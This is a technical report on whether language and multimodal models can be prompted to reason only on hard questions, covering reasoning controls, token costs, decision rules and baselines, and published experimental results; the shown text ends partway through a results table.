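# Can language and multimodal models judge problem difficulty and choose how much to reason by prompting alone?

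## What does it mean for a model to choose how much to reason, and what counts as prompting alone?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. A multimodal model works the same way but also takes in images, and sometimes sound or video. Either kind of model can give a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it, or write out a chain of thought and then answer. The chain of thought uses extra tokens and helps only on some questions. The simplest way to try to get reasoning only where it helps is to add an instruction to the prompt to reason on hard questions and answer easy ones directly.

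In this report, a model chooses how much to reason if it writes a chain of thought on some questions and not on others, and if its own output, rather than a setting fixed by someone else, determines which questions get one.

### Tokens, chains of thought and what they cost

Google's developer guide for the Gemini models gives examples of easy and hard requests. An easy one is "Where was DeepMind founded?", because the answer, London, requires no working out. A hard one is the first problem of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students: find the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b.

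A chain of thought for the AIME problem might run as follows. In base b, 17 stands for b + 7 and 97 stands for 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 is at least 17, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

A model that answers directly has to produce "70" without first writing out any of this working. Written steps help because later tokens depend on them. Once the 56 is written down, for example, listing its divisors is easy. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives much the same explanation and adds that written reasoning gives a model room to check a result and abandon a bad approach.

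Providers charge for reasoning tokens. Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At $50 per million, 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.5 cents and 30,000 cost $1.50. Reasoning also takes time, since the model writes these tokens one after another before it answers.

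Older models wrote a chain of thought mainly when a prompt asked for one. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write one by default, because their developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and longer reasoning produced more correct answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these models, defines their output as a reasoning process followed by a final answer. Because these models reason by default, they often write a full chain of thought even for "What is 2 + 3?", which the survey calls overthinking.

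Openly released models write their reasoning as ordinary text between two special markers that open and close a thinking block. Everything after the closing marker is the reply. Companies that sell access to their models usually hide the block. Anthropic returns a summary of it or an empty field, OpenAI returns no reasoning text, and both charge for every reasoning token.

### Switches, effort levels and budgets

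A hybrid reasoning model offers both a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode, or several levels of reasoning effort. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the controls for reasoning into three kinds: an on/off switch, a short list of effort levels such as low, medium and high, and a numeric budget of reasoning tokens. Of the 21 open multimodal models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), 13 have an official thinking mode.

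Some models in current use accept only part of this range, and several of the newest no longer let the user switch reasoning off.

| Model | Main control | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | On/off switch | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Effort: low, medium, high | No, low is the lowest level |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Yes, with a budget of 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Effort: low, medium, high | No, low is the lowest level |
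| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Effort levels and a switch | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Effort levels | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Effort levels | No, it rejects the level "none" |

Being unable to turn a model's reasoning off matters less when the model can reason very briefly. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort used 14 thinking tokens on average, about one short sentence. The choice for such a model is between very little reasoning and a lot.

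Several of these controls are text. gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, takes its effort level from a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. The phrase works because OpenAI trained the models to follow it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model solves 50.4 percent of the AIME 2025 problems at low effort, 80.0 percent at medium and 92.5 percent at high. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 85.9, 88.0 and 90.0 percent at the same three settings.

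Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a similar device. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the largest models to reason, then trained them further on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. The examples carried a flag, "/think" or "/no_think", in the user's message or the system prompt. If a conversation had several flags, the last one applied. The smaller models learned both modes from the large models' outputs, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains.

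Token budgets can be soft or hard. Google's budget guides the model, which may overshoot or undershoot it. Qwen3 has a hard budget. When its reasoning reaches a length set by the user, the system stops it and inserts an instruction to give the solution now because time is short. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has. A hard cut limits the number of reasoning tokens but doesn't help distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

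### Forcing no-thinking with a closed block

A model continues whatever text it receives, so whoever controls that text can write the start of its reply. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (April 2025) used this to turn off reasoning in a model that had no setting for it. Their method, called NoThinking, starts the reply with a completed thinking block that contains only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then goes straight to its solution.

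Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, write the difference as a change in what is input and what is output:

- Thinking: the input is the prompt and an opening marker; the model generates thoughts, a closing marker and a conclusion.
- No-thinking: the input is the prompt, an opening marker, fake thoughts and a closing marker; the model generates only the conclusion.

The fake thoughts can be a sentence like Ma's or nothing at all.

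Ma and colleagues worked mainly with a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most of the other benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics and programming, NoThinking did worse on the first attempt when neither method had a token limit. It did better under a tight limit. At 700 tokens on problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, NoThinking scored 51.3 percent and thinking scored 28.9 percent. Part of that gap arises because a 700-token limit often stops a reasoning model before it has finished thinking and forces it to give a final answer. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again on first attempts.

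Tan and colleagues note that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 use the same closed block as their official off switch. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 to answer directly after an empty block, while Ma's model had never learned what to do after one. The exact prompt also matters. For the Qwen3.5 models in *S1Arena-MM*, an empty thought and the official off setting are the same prompt. For some other models, including Gemma 4, the thinking prompt also contains a flag that stays in place when the thought is empty. Those models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an emptied thought than with thinking properly off.

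An empty thinking block also doesn't guarantee a direct answer. NoThinking lets the model write a step-by-step solution after the closing marker, and Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Inertia* that a model with its thinking mode disabled can still reason in its ordinary reply.

### Four ways to choose the mode

A closed block forces one mode on every question it is used for. Someone or something still has to decide which questions those are.

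Most of the controls above let the user decide how much the model reasons. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, a service whose value the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The user has to pick a level before knowing whether it will help, and a correct answer does not show whether a lower level would have been enough.

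With a self-selection prompt, the model chooses how much to reason and answers the question in a single response. The prompt might be, "If the question is easy, give only the answer. If it is hard, reason step by step first." In the notation of Ning and colleagues, the model receives a question q and an instruction T and produces a response r. It does not output the mode m separately, so readers have to identify the chosen mode from the response.

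A judge-then-solve prompt uses two calls. In the first, the model reads the question and returns only a difficulty rating or the name of a reasoning mode. A short script then sends the question again with the corresponding mode switched on. The extra call uses more tokens, but it records the decision and lets the script enforce it.

The last possibility is a trained policy or an outside router. Developers can train a model, often by reinforcement learning, to open a thinking block on some questions and skip it on others. Or they can leave the model's weights unchanged and have a separate classifier make that choice. Ning and colleagues list one example, Self-Route, a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

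Prompting alone means changing only the text given to the model, with no change to its weights and no outside program that reads its internal state. The self-selection prompt and the judge-then-solve prompt meet that definition. A mode set by the user does not count as a prompted choice, even if the setting is a phrase like "Reasoning: low", because the user has judged how much reasoning is needed. Trained policies and routers do not count either, because they add something besides the prompt. The term "prompt-tuning" can be misleading here, because Ning and colleagues use it for all methods in which the model picks its mode during one response, including some that involve training.

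They also describe systems that start in a fast mode and can switch to longer reasoning partway through. One version switches when words such as "wait" or "hmm" appear, another when the model's token probabilities show high uncertainty. Neither needs training, but in both an outside program decides whether to switch, after the model has begun to answer.

An instruction is harder to classify when the model has already been trained to choose whether to reason. Anthropic's current models make that choice on each request, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests wording for developers who want less reasoning, ending "When in doubt, respond directly." Adding this wording changes only the text, so it strictly counts as prompting alone. But the company describes such guidance as shifting the model's threshold for thinking, which means the model already had one. If the model then reasons on the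 AIME problem and not on the DeepMind question, it might well have done so without the instruction. Separating the prompt's effect from that of training requires a comparison with the same model without the instruction.

Qwen3 is an intermediate case. It was trained to use two modes and to follow a flag that selects between them. If a prompt instead tells it to pick a mode according to difficulty, it has to judge the difficulty itself, which following a flag doesn't require.

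### The four steps of a prompted choice

For a prompt to produce a good choice of how much to reason, the model has to estimate how hard the question is, report that estimate or otherwise let it affect the output, compare it with some threshold, and act on the result.

One method that Tan and colleagues study makes all four explicit. It asks the model how confident it is, with ten verbal bins to choose from. The lowest bin is for a chance of at most 10 percent, and the highest, "Almost certain", is for 90 percent or more. If the model's confidence C is greater than a threshold λ fixed in advance, the system skips the reasoning; otherwise the model reasons. If λ is 0.8, for example, a confidence of 0.95 on the DeepMind question leads to a direct answer, and a confidence of 0.3 on the AIME problem leads to a chain of thought.

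Each step can fail even when the others work. Sensing is difficult because the model decides before it reasons, so it has only the question to go on. Tan and colleagues contrast this with early exit, where a system decides when to stop during the reasoning and can use the steps written so far. The AIME problem is a single sentence about divisibility, and little in its wording shows that a solution takes several steps. The model also has to judge model-relative difficulty, which is how often that particular model fails the question. A problem that most people find hard may be routine for it.

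Reporting can fail even if sensing succeeds. A model's internal activations may differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong, while the confidence it writes down is 0.95 for both. No threshold λ can then separate them. Even when the reported confidences differ, λ can be badly set. At 0.2, for example, the AIME problem above would get no reasoning. The best λ depends on how much reasoning improves the answer and what the extra tokens cost.

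The last step is acting on the judgment of difficulty. A model may call a question easy and still write two pages of working, or call it hard and answer in one line.

With a judge-then-solve prompt, the model gives a difficulty rating that an experimenter can check against its actual failures. The experimenter can also change λ without changing the prompt, and code does the switching. With a self-selection prompt, the model may not give a rating, the threshold depends on what the model treats as "hard", and the model has to carry out the decision itself. When a self-selection prompt fails, it is often impossible to tell from the response alone whether the model misjudged the difficulty, applied a
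 poor threshold, or failed to carry out its decision.

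## When is reasoning worth its cost, and how can a good choice be told from a random one?

Reasoning is worth its cost on a question if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the extra tokens are worth. To put this as a formula, give a correct answer the value 1 and a wrong one the value 0, and let c be the price of a token in the same units. If a correct answer is worth as much as 20,000 tokens, c is 1/20,000. For one model and one question, let p₁ be the probability of a correct answer with reasoning and n₁ the tokens it takes, and let p₀ and n₀ be the same quantities without reasoning. The expected value of each option is then:

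- With reasoning: p₁ − c·n₁
- Without reasoning: p₀ − c·n₀

The model should therefore reason when

p₁ − p₀ > c·(n₁ − n₀).

Reasoning is worth its cost when it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least the cost of the extra tokens divided by the value of a correct answer. At $50 per million tokens, 4,000 extra tokens cost 20 cents. If a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, reasoning has to raise accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. If it is worth $100, 0.2 percentage points is enough.

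*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking on and off. Accuracy was 77.1 percent at 8,728 tokens per question with thinking and 53.0 percent at 1,943 tokens without. Thinking therefore used 281 extra tokens per question for each percentage point gained, or about 28,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

An average gain like this doesn't show whether choosing when to reason would help. The 24 points could come from a modest improvement on every question, in which case no question would be a better choice for reasoning than another. They could also come from a quarter of the questions going from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. A model that could identify those questions could then get almost the whole gain by reasoning only on them.

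### Difficulty is not benefit

The four invented questions below use a price of one correct answer per 20,000 tokens.

| Question | Correct directly | Correct with reasoning | Benefit | Extra tokens | Cost of tokens | Reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | 400 | 0.02 | No |
| Helped by reasoning | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 | 4,000 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Hopeless either way | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 | 12,000 | 0.60 | No |
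| Harmed by reasoning | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | No |

The hopeless question is the hardest of the four. A model that perfectly followed the instruction "reason if the question is hard" would use 12,000 tokens on it, three times as many as it uses where reasoning works, and gain one percentage point. Difficulty still helps predict the benefit of reasoning, because easy questions can't gain much. If a model's direct answers are right 98 percent of the time, reasoning can add at most 2 percentage points. Reasoning could add much more on a hard question, but it may not.

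In practice, models fail some questions however long they reason. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, tried to train a small model to choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The puzzles came in two difficulty levels, but correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both, and using more tokens almost never solved a puzzle that the model had failed. Training collapsed to a single mode every time because the long mode had no advantage.

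Reasoning can also make answers worse. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it when the prompt included one worked example. Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, compared the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on OCRBench, which mostly asks models to read text in images. The Thinking version scored 1.6 to 4.5 points lower at all three sizes tested and used roughly 6 to 12 times as many tokens. The two versions were trained separately, so the gap is not purely an effect of reasoning. One likely cause of worse answers is that each written step is another chance to make a mistake. If each of five steps is right 95 percent of the time, all five are right only 77 percent of the time, which is worse than a direct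 answer that is right 85 percent of the time. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats noise in the intermediate steps as an important factor in whether a chain of thought beats a direct answer.

The right choices in the table depend on how many tokens a correct answer is worth. If it is worth only 5,000, the 4,000 tokens for the second question equal 0.80 of a correct answer, more than the benefit of 0.60, so the model should answer directly. If it is worth 100,000, the model should reason even on the easy question, which takes 400 tokens. Reasoning on the last question is not worthwhile at any value.

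An instruction that mentions only "simple" and "hard" questions doesn't specify how large a gain in accuracy would justify more reasoning. The self-selection prompt that Ning and colleagues wrote for Qwen3.5, for example, mentions only simple, medium and complex problems. With such a prompt, two models could judge difficulty equally well and still differ greatly in how often they reason.

A numeric threshold can be adjusted in a way that the word "hard" cannot. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes a system that answers directly when a 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence in its short mode is above a threshold. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a threshold of 0.75 sent 62 problems to the short mode and gave 83.8 percent accuracy overall. Lowering it to 0.70 sent 155 problems there and gave 82.2 percent. A developer who knows the price of a token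 can choose between those two settings.

### What counts as answering without reasoning?

Measuring the benefit requires a value for p₀, which depends heavily on how the experimenter gets the direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) used two methods in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In the "requested" baseline, they asked the model for its final answer only. In the "forced" baseline, they also wrote the opening of the model's answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

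Their strongest model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On the MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, a chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone and by 16.0 points over forcing the answer. Most of the difference between these gains arose because the model still worked problems out in its visible reply when asked for the answer alone. Its replies to that request went past 16 tokens on 79 percent of the problems.

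For the decision rule, p₀ should come from what the system will do when it skips reasoning, and n₀ should include any working in the visible reply. If a script only switches off Qwen4-Max's reasoning mode and asks for the answer, the benefit of reasoning is 2.7 points, so there is little to gain from choosing well when to reason. The benefit is 16.0 points if the script also cuts the reply short.

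### How much could a perfect chooser gain?

*DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain from choosing perfectly. The researchers began with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens and low when one token gets nearly all of it. They sampled ten solutions to each of 300 mathematics problems at every difficulty level, using levels assigned by GPT-4o. Average entropy was high on easy problems, about 22 to 25 percent lower on medium ones, and high again on hard ones.

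High entropy on hard problems is unsurprising, since the models often failed them. Liu and colleagues interpret the high entropy on easy problems as overthinking, where the model stays uncertain about something it can already solve. That is plausible, but the entropy could also arise because an easy problem allows many acceptable wordings. Entropy per token doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer.

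They then designed three strategies, each with its own opening text, sampling temperature and token limit:

- **Easy:** the system writes a brief thought that the problem looks straightforward, closes the thinking block and allows 40 percent of the full token limit.
- **Normal:** the system opens the thinking block with a sentence about working in clear, logical steps and allows the full limit.
- **Hard:** the system opens the block with a sentence about outlining the main method while watching resources, and allows half the limit.

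The Hard strategy allows less reasoning than Normal. Liu and colleagues call this "fail fast". They expect the model to fail most hard problems however long it reasons, so they treat them like the hopeless question in the table.

To find the best possible choice, the researchers ran all three strategies on every question. They then used the correct answers to pick the successful strategy that had used the fewest tokens, or the one that had used the fewest overall if none had succeeded. This selection method, called an oracle, saved about 50 percent of tokens and raised accuracy by over 10 percent. Its accuracy gain over the best fixed strategy was 7.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 7.9, 12.3 and 16.2 points for three other models.

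The oracle's accuracy is inflated because it counts a question as correct if any of three tries succeeds. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-4B went from 50.5 percent with Normal to 70.2 percent with the oracle. But random guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time in one try and at least once in three tries 58 percent of the time. On AIME 2025, where lucky guesses are rare, the oracle solved 17 of 30 problems and Normal solved 16.

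The token savings are more convincing. On the MATH benchmark, the oracle reached 98.0 percent with 1,279 tokens per problem, while Normal reached 96.2 percent with 2,662. The oracle chose Easy for 82.3 percent of all questions, though that share presumably includes questions that no mode answered correctly, where it chose Easy only because Easy used the fewest tokens.

A practical selector must choose a strategy before any answers are available. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do this using the model's internal state just after it reads the question. Compared with always using Normal, the probe saved 22.4 percent of tokens on Qwen3-4B and about 10 percent on two other models, with comparable or better accuracy. The oracle saved about 63 percent on Qwen3-4B by the same measure, so the probe achieved roughly a third of the possible saving, though some token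 limits differed. The probe goes beyond prompting alone, but its results provide a baseline for prompt-based selection.

Visual questions seem to leave at least as much room to cut back on reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 1,000 random questions with part of its usual process removed. In one test, the model described the relevant parts of the image, then answered from that description alone, without the image or a reasoning stage. It got 36.7 percent right. In the other test, it saw the image and answered directly, and got 32.1 percent right. The two shares shouldn't be added because the same question can pass both tests, and some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. Even so, the model's full reasoning was probably unnecessary on about a third of the questions.

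Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini shorten the model's correct responses as far as it could without changing the answer. In 35.4 percent of cases, the original was more than three times as long as the shortened version. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini already had the answer, so its shortened versions may leave out steps that the original model needed to find it.

### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

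If reasoning is unnecessary on easy questions, damaging it there should make little difference. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps and corrupted one step, for example by changing a number in a calculation or inserting a confident statement of the wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there.

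The corrupted step led Google's Gemma-2-9B to a wrong final answer more often on test sets where its ordinary accuracy was lower. This happened in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the model's ordinary accuracy was 86.5 percent. The rate was 22.3 percent on MMLU, where accuracy was 74.8 percent, and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult logic and language tasks, where accuracy was 57.9 percent.

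The kind of corruption might explain part of this, since only GSM8K had its numbers altered. Jia and Mu therefore made the same kind of change to multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5 percent of the answers went wrong. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same ordering of the three sets. The pattern was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with rates of 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 percent. In a random sample for Gemma, human annotators also found a smaller effect than the automatic labels did, with rates of 0, 15 and 24 percent. The effect kept the same direction in these checks, but they covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions that the models had first answered correctly.

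These results make it more plausible that the benefit of reasoning tends to rise with difficulty, at least until questions become too hard for the model to solve, but they don't measure that benefit. The model usually recovered after a corrupted step on GSM8K, but it was free to write more steps, so its recovery doesn't show that it could have answered without any. When Ariel and colleagues forced 29 open models to answer GSM8K questions immediately, the models were right only about a quarter of the time.

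### The difficulty curve

A simple test of a model's choices is whether it skips reasoning more often on questions that are easier for it. The experimenter first measures each question's difficulty for that model by repeatedly sampling direct answers. If three out of ten are right, the difficulty is 0.7. In separate runs, the experimenter tells the model to choose whether to reason and records what it does. If the questions are sorted into five groups from easiest to hardest, a model that chooses well might skip reasoning 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the time. A model choosing at random could have the same average rate, 46 percent, but its rate would be about the same in every group. Groups are needed because ten samples measure a single question's difficulty poorly, with a standard error of about 0.16 for a question that the model gets right half the time.

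Kassenaar and colleagues plotted a version of this curve for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained to begin each response with NoThink, Short or Long. On MATH-500, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the model used NoThink for most of the easiest problems and few of the hardest. The ratings reflect difficulty for people, but the model's accuracy also fell with each increase in level.

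A falling line can mislead in several ways. For example, a model that reasons only on questions that resemble mathematics would produce one on a mix of trivia and contest problems, without judging how hard any individual question is. Drawing the line within a single benchmark removes most of that effect.

A model may also write more on harder questions without being instructed to. Ariel and colleagues found that models asked for only the answer were already more likely to write a long reply to harder questions. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply by 1.11. Over the whole range from 0 to 100, that would raise a 30 percent chance to about 55 percent. To show that an instruction has an effect, the chance of a long reply must rise more steeply with difficulty than it does for the same model without the instruction.

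Experimenters also have to check the reply for reasoning, because a model can still reason there after its thinking block is closed. Models trained with AutoThink sometimes did this. That method comes from *Learning When to Think* (2025), which is a different paper from Kassenaar's.

The curve tests whether a model responds to difficulty, but the decision rule depends on how much reasoning helps. If tokens have a price, an ideal chooser also skips reasoning on hopeless questions, so its no-thinking rate would fall as difficulty increases and then rise again on the hardest questions. Sampling both modes on every question and plotting the no-thinking rate against the measured benefit of reasoning avoids this problem, but takes about twice as much compute or more.

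### The random-mixture baseline

The difficulty curve doesn't show whether the choices improved the results. For that, the method has to be compared with a coin toss that costs the same. Suppose a system ignores the question and reasons with probability s. Let T_think and T_direct be the average tokens when the model always reasons and when it never does, and let A_think and A_direct be the corresponding accuracies. The system's average cost is s·T_think + (1 − s)·T_direct. Setting this equal to T, the average cost of the method under test, gives

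s = (T − T_direct) / (T_think − T_direct)

and the expected accuracy of the coin toss is

s·A_think + (1 − s)·A_direct.

In an invented example with 100 questions, direct answers average 500 tokens and get 60 right, full reasoning averages 4,500 tokens and gets 80 right, and a self-selection prompt averages 2,500 tokens and gets 72 right. Then s = 2,000/4,000 = 0.5, and the coin toss is expected to get 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 right, so the prompt is 2 points better than chance. Compared with full reasoning, the prompt uses 44 percent fewer tokens and loses 8 points, while the coin toss uses just as few tokens and loses 10. Without the coin toss for comparison, the prompt's result might look like successful choosing.

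Suppose that, of 100 questions, a model gets 55 right with or without reasoning, 25 only with reasoning, 5 only without it, and 15 in neither case. A perfect chooser reasons only on the 25 that need it and gets 85 right. If each question takes the average number of tokens for answering with or without reasoning, the perfect chooser uses an average of 1,500 tokens per question. Choosing at random with the same average number of tokens gets 65 right, so perfect choices improve accuracy by 20 percentage points.

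A lead of 2 points on 100 questions could easily be luck, since the standard error of the prompt's accuracy is about 4.5 points. Even with 500 questions, the standard error is 2 points, though comparing the methods on the same questions makes a real difference easier to detect.

The total T must include every token the method uses, including those in the first call of a judge-then-solve prompt. The instruction may also change the answers, for instance by making every chain of thought shorter. To isolate the effect of the choice, an experimenter can record which mode the model picked for each question and then look up the answer it gave in that mode without the instruction. The formula needs only average tokens and accuracies, so readers can apply it to published results such as those for AutoThink and HRBench.

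### Other comparisons a method has to survive

If reasoning lowers accuracy on average, a method for choosing when to reason can beat random choice and still not be worth using. Suppose direct answers get 60 problems right at 500 tokens and full reasoning gets only 50 right at 4,500. A method that gets 58 right at 2,500 tokens beats full reasoning, and it beats a random mixture of the two at the same token count, which gets 55. But always answering directly is better still, because it gets 60 right with a fifth of the method's tokens.

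Medium effort on every question can be harder to beat than the random mixture. The mixture's accuracy lies on a straight line between never reasoning and always reasoning fully. If the first 2,000 tokens of reasoning help more than the next 2,000, reasoning moderately on every question gives accuracy above that line. In the earlier example, a medium setting using 2,500 tokens might get 76 right, 4 more than the self-selection prompt, without judging difficulty. Similarly, in tests by Ning and colleagues on Qwen3.5-9B, a fixed medium token budget scored 51.4 percent and their self-selection prompt 47.6 percent, with nearly the same saving in tokens.

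According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 improves its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent but uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. Users who want to use fewer tokens can lower the setting, so a prompted choice of how much to reason has to do better than lowering the setting.

Kassenaar and colleagues made this kind of stricter comparison. They trained three more versions of their model, each fixed to one mode, and drew a line through their results for accuracy and token use. On MATH-500, the model that chose its own mode scored 78.2 percent with 2,811 tokens, while the same accuracy on the line required 27 percent more tokens. On AIME problems, nearly all of which need long reasoning, the model that chose its own mode did no better than the line.

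A tight token limit can distort all of these comparisons by making full reasoning look worse than it is, as in the 700-token test by Ma and colleagues. If, in the invented example, the limit cuts off 8 answers that would have been right, full reasoning gets 72 instead of 80, and the coin toss at s = 0.5 gets 66 instead of 70. A method that gets 69 right and loses no answers to the limit then appears to beat chance by 3 points, but it would be 1 point below chance if the limit were high enough for every answer to finish.

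Experimenters can guard against this by reporting how many responses were cut off in each mode, or by raising the token limit until almost none are. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.6 percent with thinking always on and 35.9 percent with it off, under a limit of 32,768 tokens. Cut-offs are a likely reason the score was so much lower with thinking on, but the researchers don't report the cut-off rates that would confirm it.

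## What happened when text models were told to reason only on hard questions?

The clearest negative result comes from *Learning When to Think*, the AutoThink paper that Tu, Lin and colleagues published in May 2025. Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning, but before training anything, the researchers tried to get selective reasoning from prompts alone. The model reasoned on some questions and not others, with no visible relation to difficulty.

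Most of the models tested were small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and they are much weaker than today's best models. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 40.0 percent of the AIME 2025 problems with full reasoning, less than half the share that gpt-oss-120b solves at high effort.

### Three dots that make reasoning optional

Tu and colleagues added an ellipsis on its own line after the marker that opens the thinking block. The model sometimes closed the block at once and wrote a short solution, and sometimes wrote a full derivation first. A plausible explanation for the early closing is that the dots look like an omitted thought, which makes closing the block a reasonable way to continue. Because the model samples its tokens at random, it can do either on the same question.

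On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ellipsis cut average token use across five mathematics benchmarks by 30 percent, from 10,633 to 7,453, while accuracy fell from 48.6 to 44.2 percent. The NoThinking prompt used only 2,528 tokens but scored 37.5 percent. From these averages alone, the ellipsis looks like a sensible compromise, and the paper describes it as preserving reasoning when needed.

The researchers then checked which problems the model reasoned on. They sampled 16 responses to each MATH-500 problem with the standard prompt, and sorted the problems into eight difficulty levels by how often the model was right. With the ellipsis prompt, the model skipped thinking at roughly the same rate at every level, instead of less often on harder problems.

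These levels measure difficulty with reasoning switched on. The model may solve a problem 16 times out of 16 with reasoning and still get it wrong when it answers directly, so even a model that chose perfectly when to reason wouldn't follow the levels exactly. But it would rarely need to reason on problems that are easy with or without reasoning, and most of those should be in the easiest levels. A flat line across the levels is therefore hard to reconcile with good choices.

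### Instructions that mention difficulty

Because the ellipsis contains no instruction about difficulty, Tu and colleagues also tried keeping it and adding one to the user's message: "Please decide whether to continue thinking based on the difficulty of the question." Average accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.9 percent and tokens from 7,453 to 6,811. The no-thinking rate still showed no meaningful pattern across the eight levels.

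The changes on individual benchmarks look haphazard. On problems from the AMC 2023 contest, the model used more tokens with the added sentence (8,796 instead of 7,980) and got fewer right (55.4 percent instead of 57.2). The largest proportional reduction in tokens, 28 percent, came on Minerva, where the model scores only 26.0 percent even with full reasoning. On MATH, its easiest set, the reduction was 7 percent.

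In July 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction in *Think How to Think* as a baseline for their training method. The instruction, which they called a Difficulty Reminder, was "Please think quickly if you find it easy. Otherwise, take your time." They used no ellipsis, so only the wording could prompt the model to shorten its reasoning. They tested it on the distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using four mathematics benchmarks and the science questions of GPQA.

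The reminder had little effect. Average token use across the five benchmarks fell by about 5 percent on the 7B model and 6 percent on the 32B model, and rose by 1 percent on the 14B model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points on all three.

The 7B model showed slight evidence of reasoning selectively, as the reminder cut its token use by 14.3 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but only 3.4 percent on AIME 2024. Results from the larger models don't support this pattern. The 14B model wrote slightly more on GSM8K with the reminder than without it, and the 32B model's largest reduction was on GPQA, where its accuracy fell from 52.0 to 49.5 percent.

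Both prompts also tell the model to reason step by step, which conflicts with the instruction to reason only on hard questions. Tu's begins "Let's think step by step", and the reminder comes after "Please reason step by step". These phrases could lead a model to write out its working even on an easy question. Neither group tested the difficulty instruction without them, so removing them might have improved the results somewhat.

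### The same prompts against a coin toss

Neither paper compares its prompts with a random mixture, but both publish the averages needed for the formula. The figures in the last column below were calculated by applying the formula to those averages, and neither paper reports them. The other cells give accuracy in percent, then average tokens.

| Model and prompt | Always reasoning | NoThinking | With the prompt | Coin toss at the same cost |
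|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, ellipsis | 48.6 (10,633) | 37.5 (2,528) | 44.2 (7,453) | 44.2 |
| Distilled 1.5B, ellipsis and difficulty sentence | 48.6 (10,633) | 37.5 (2,528) | 42.9 (6,811) | 43.4 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, ellipsis | 56.7 (5,817) | 44.6 (2,403) | 55.4 (5,511) | 55.6 |
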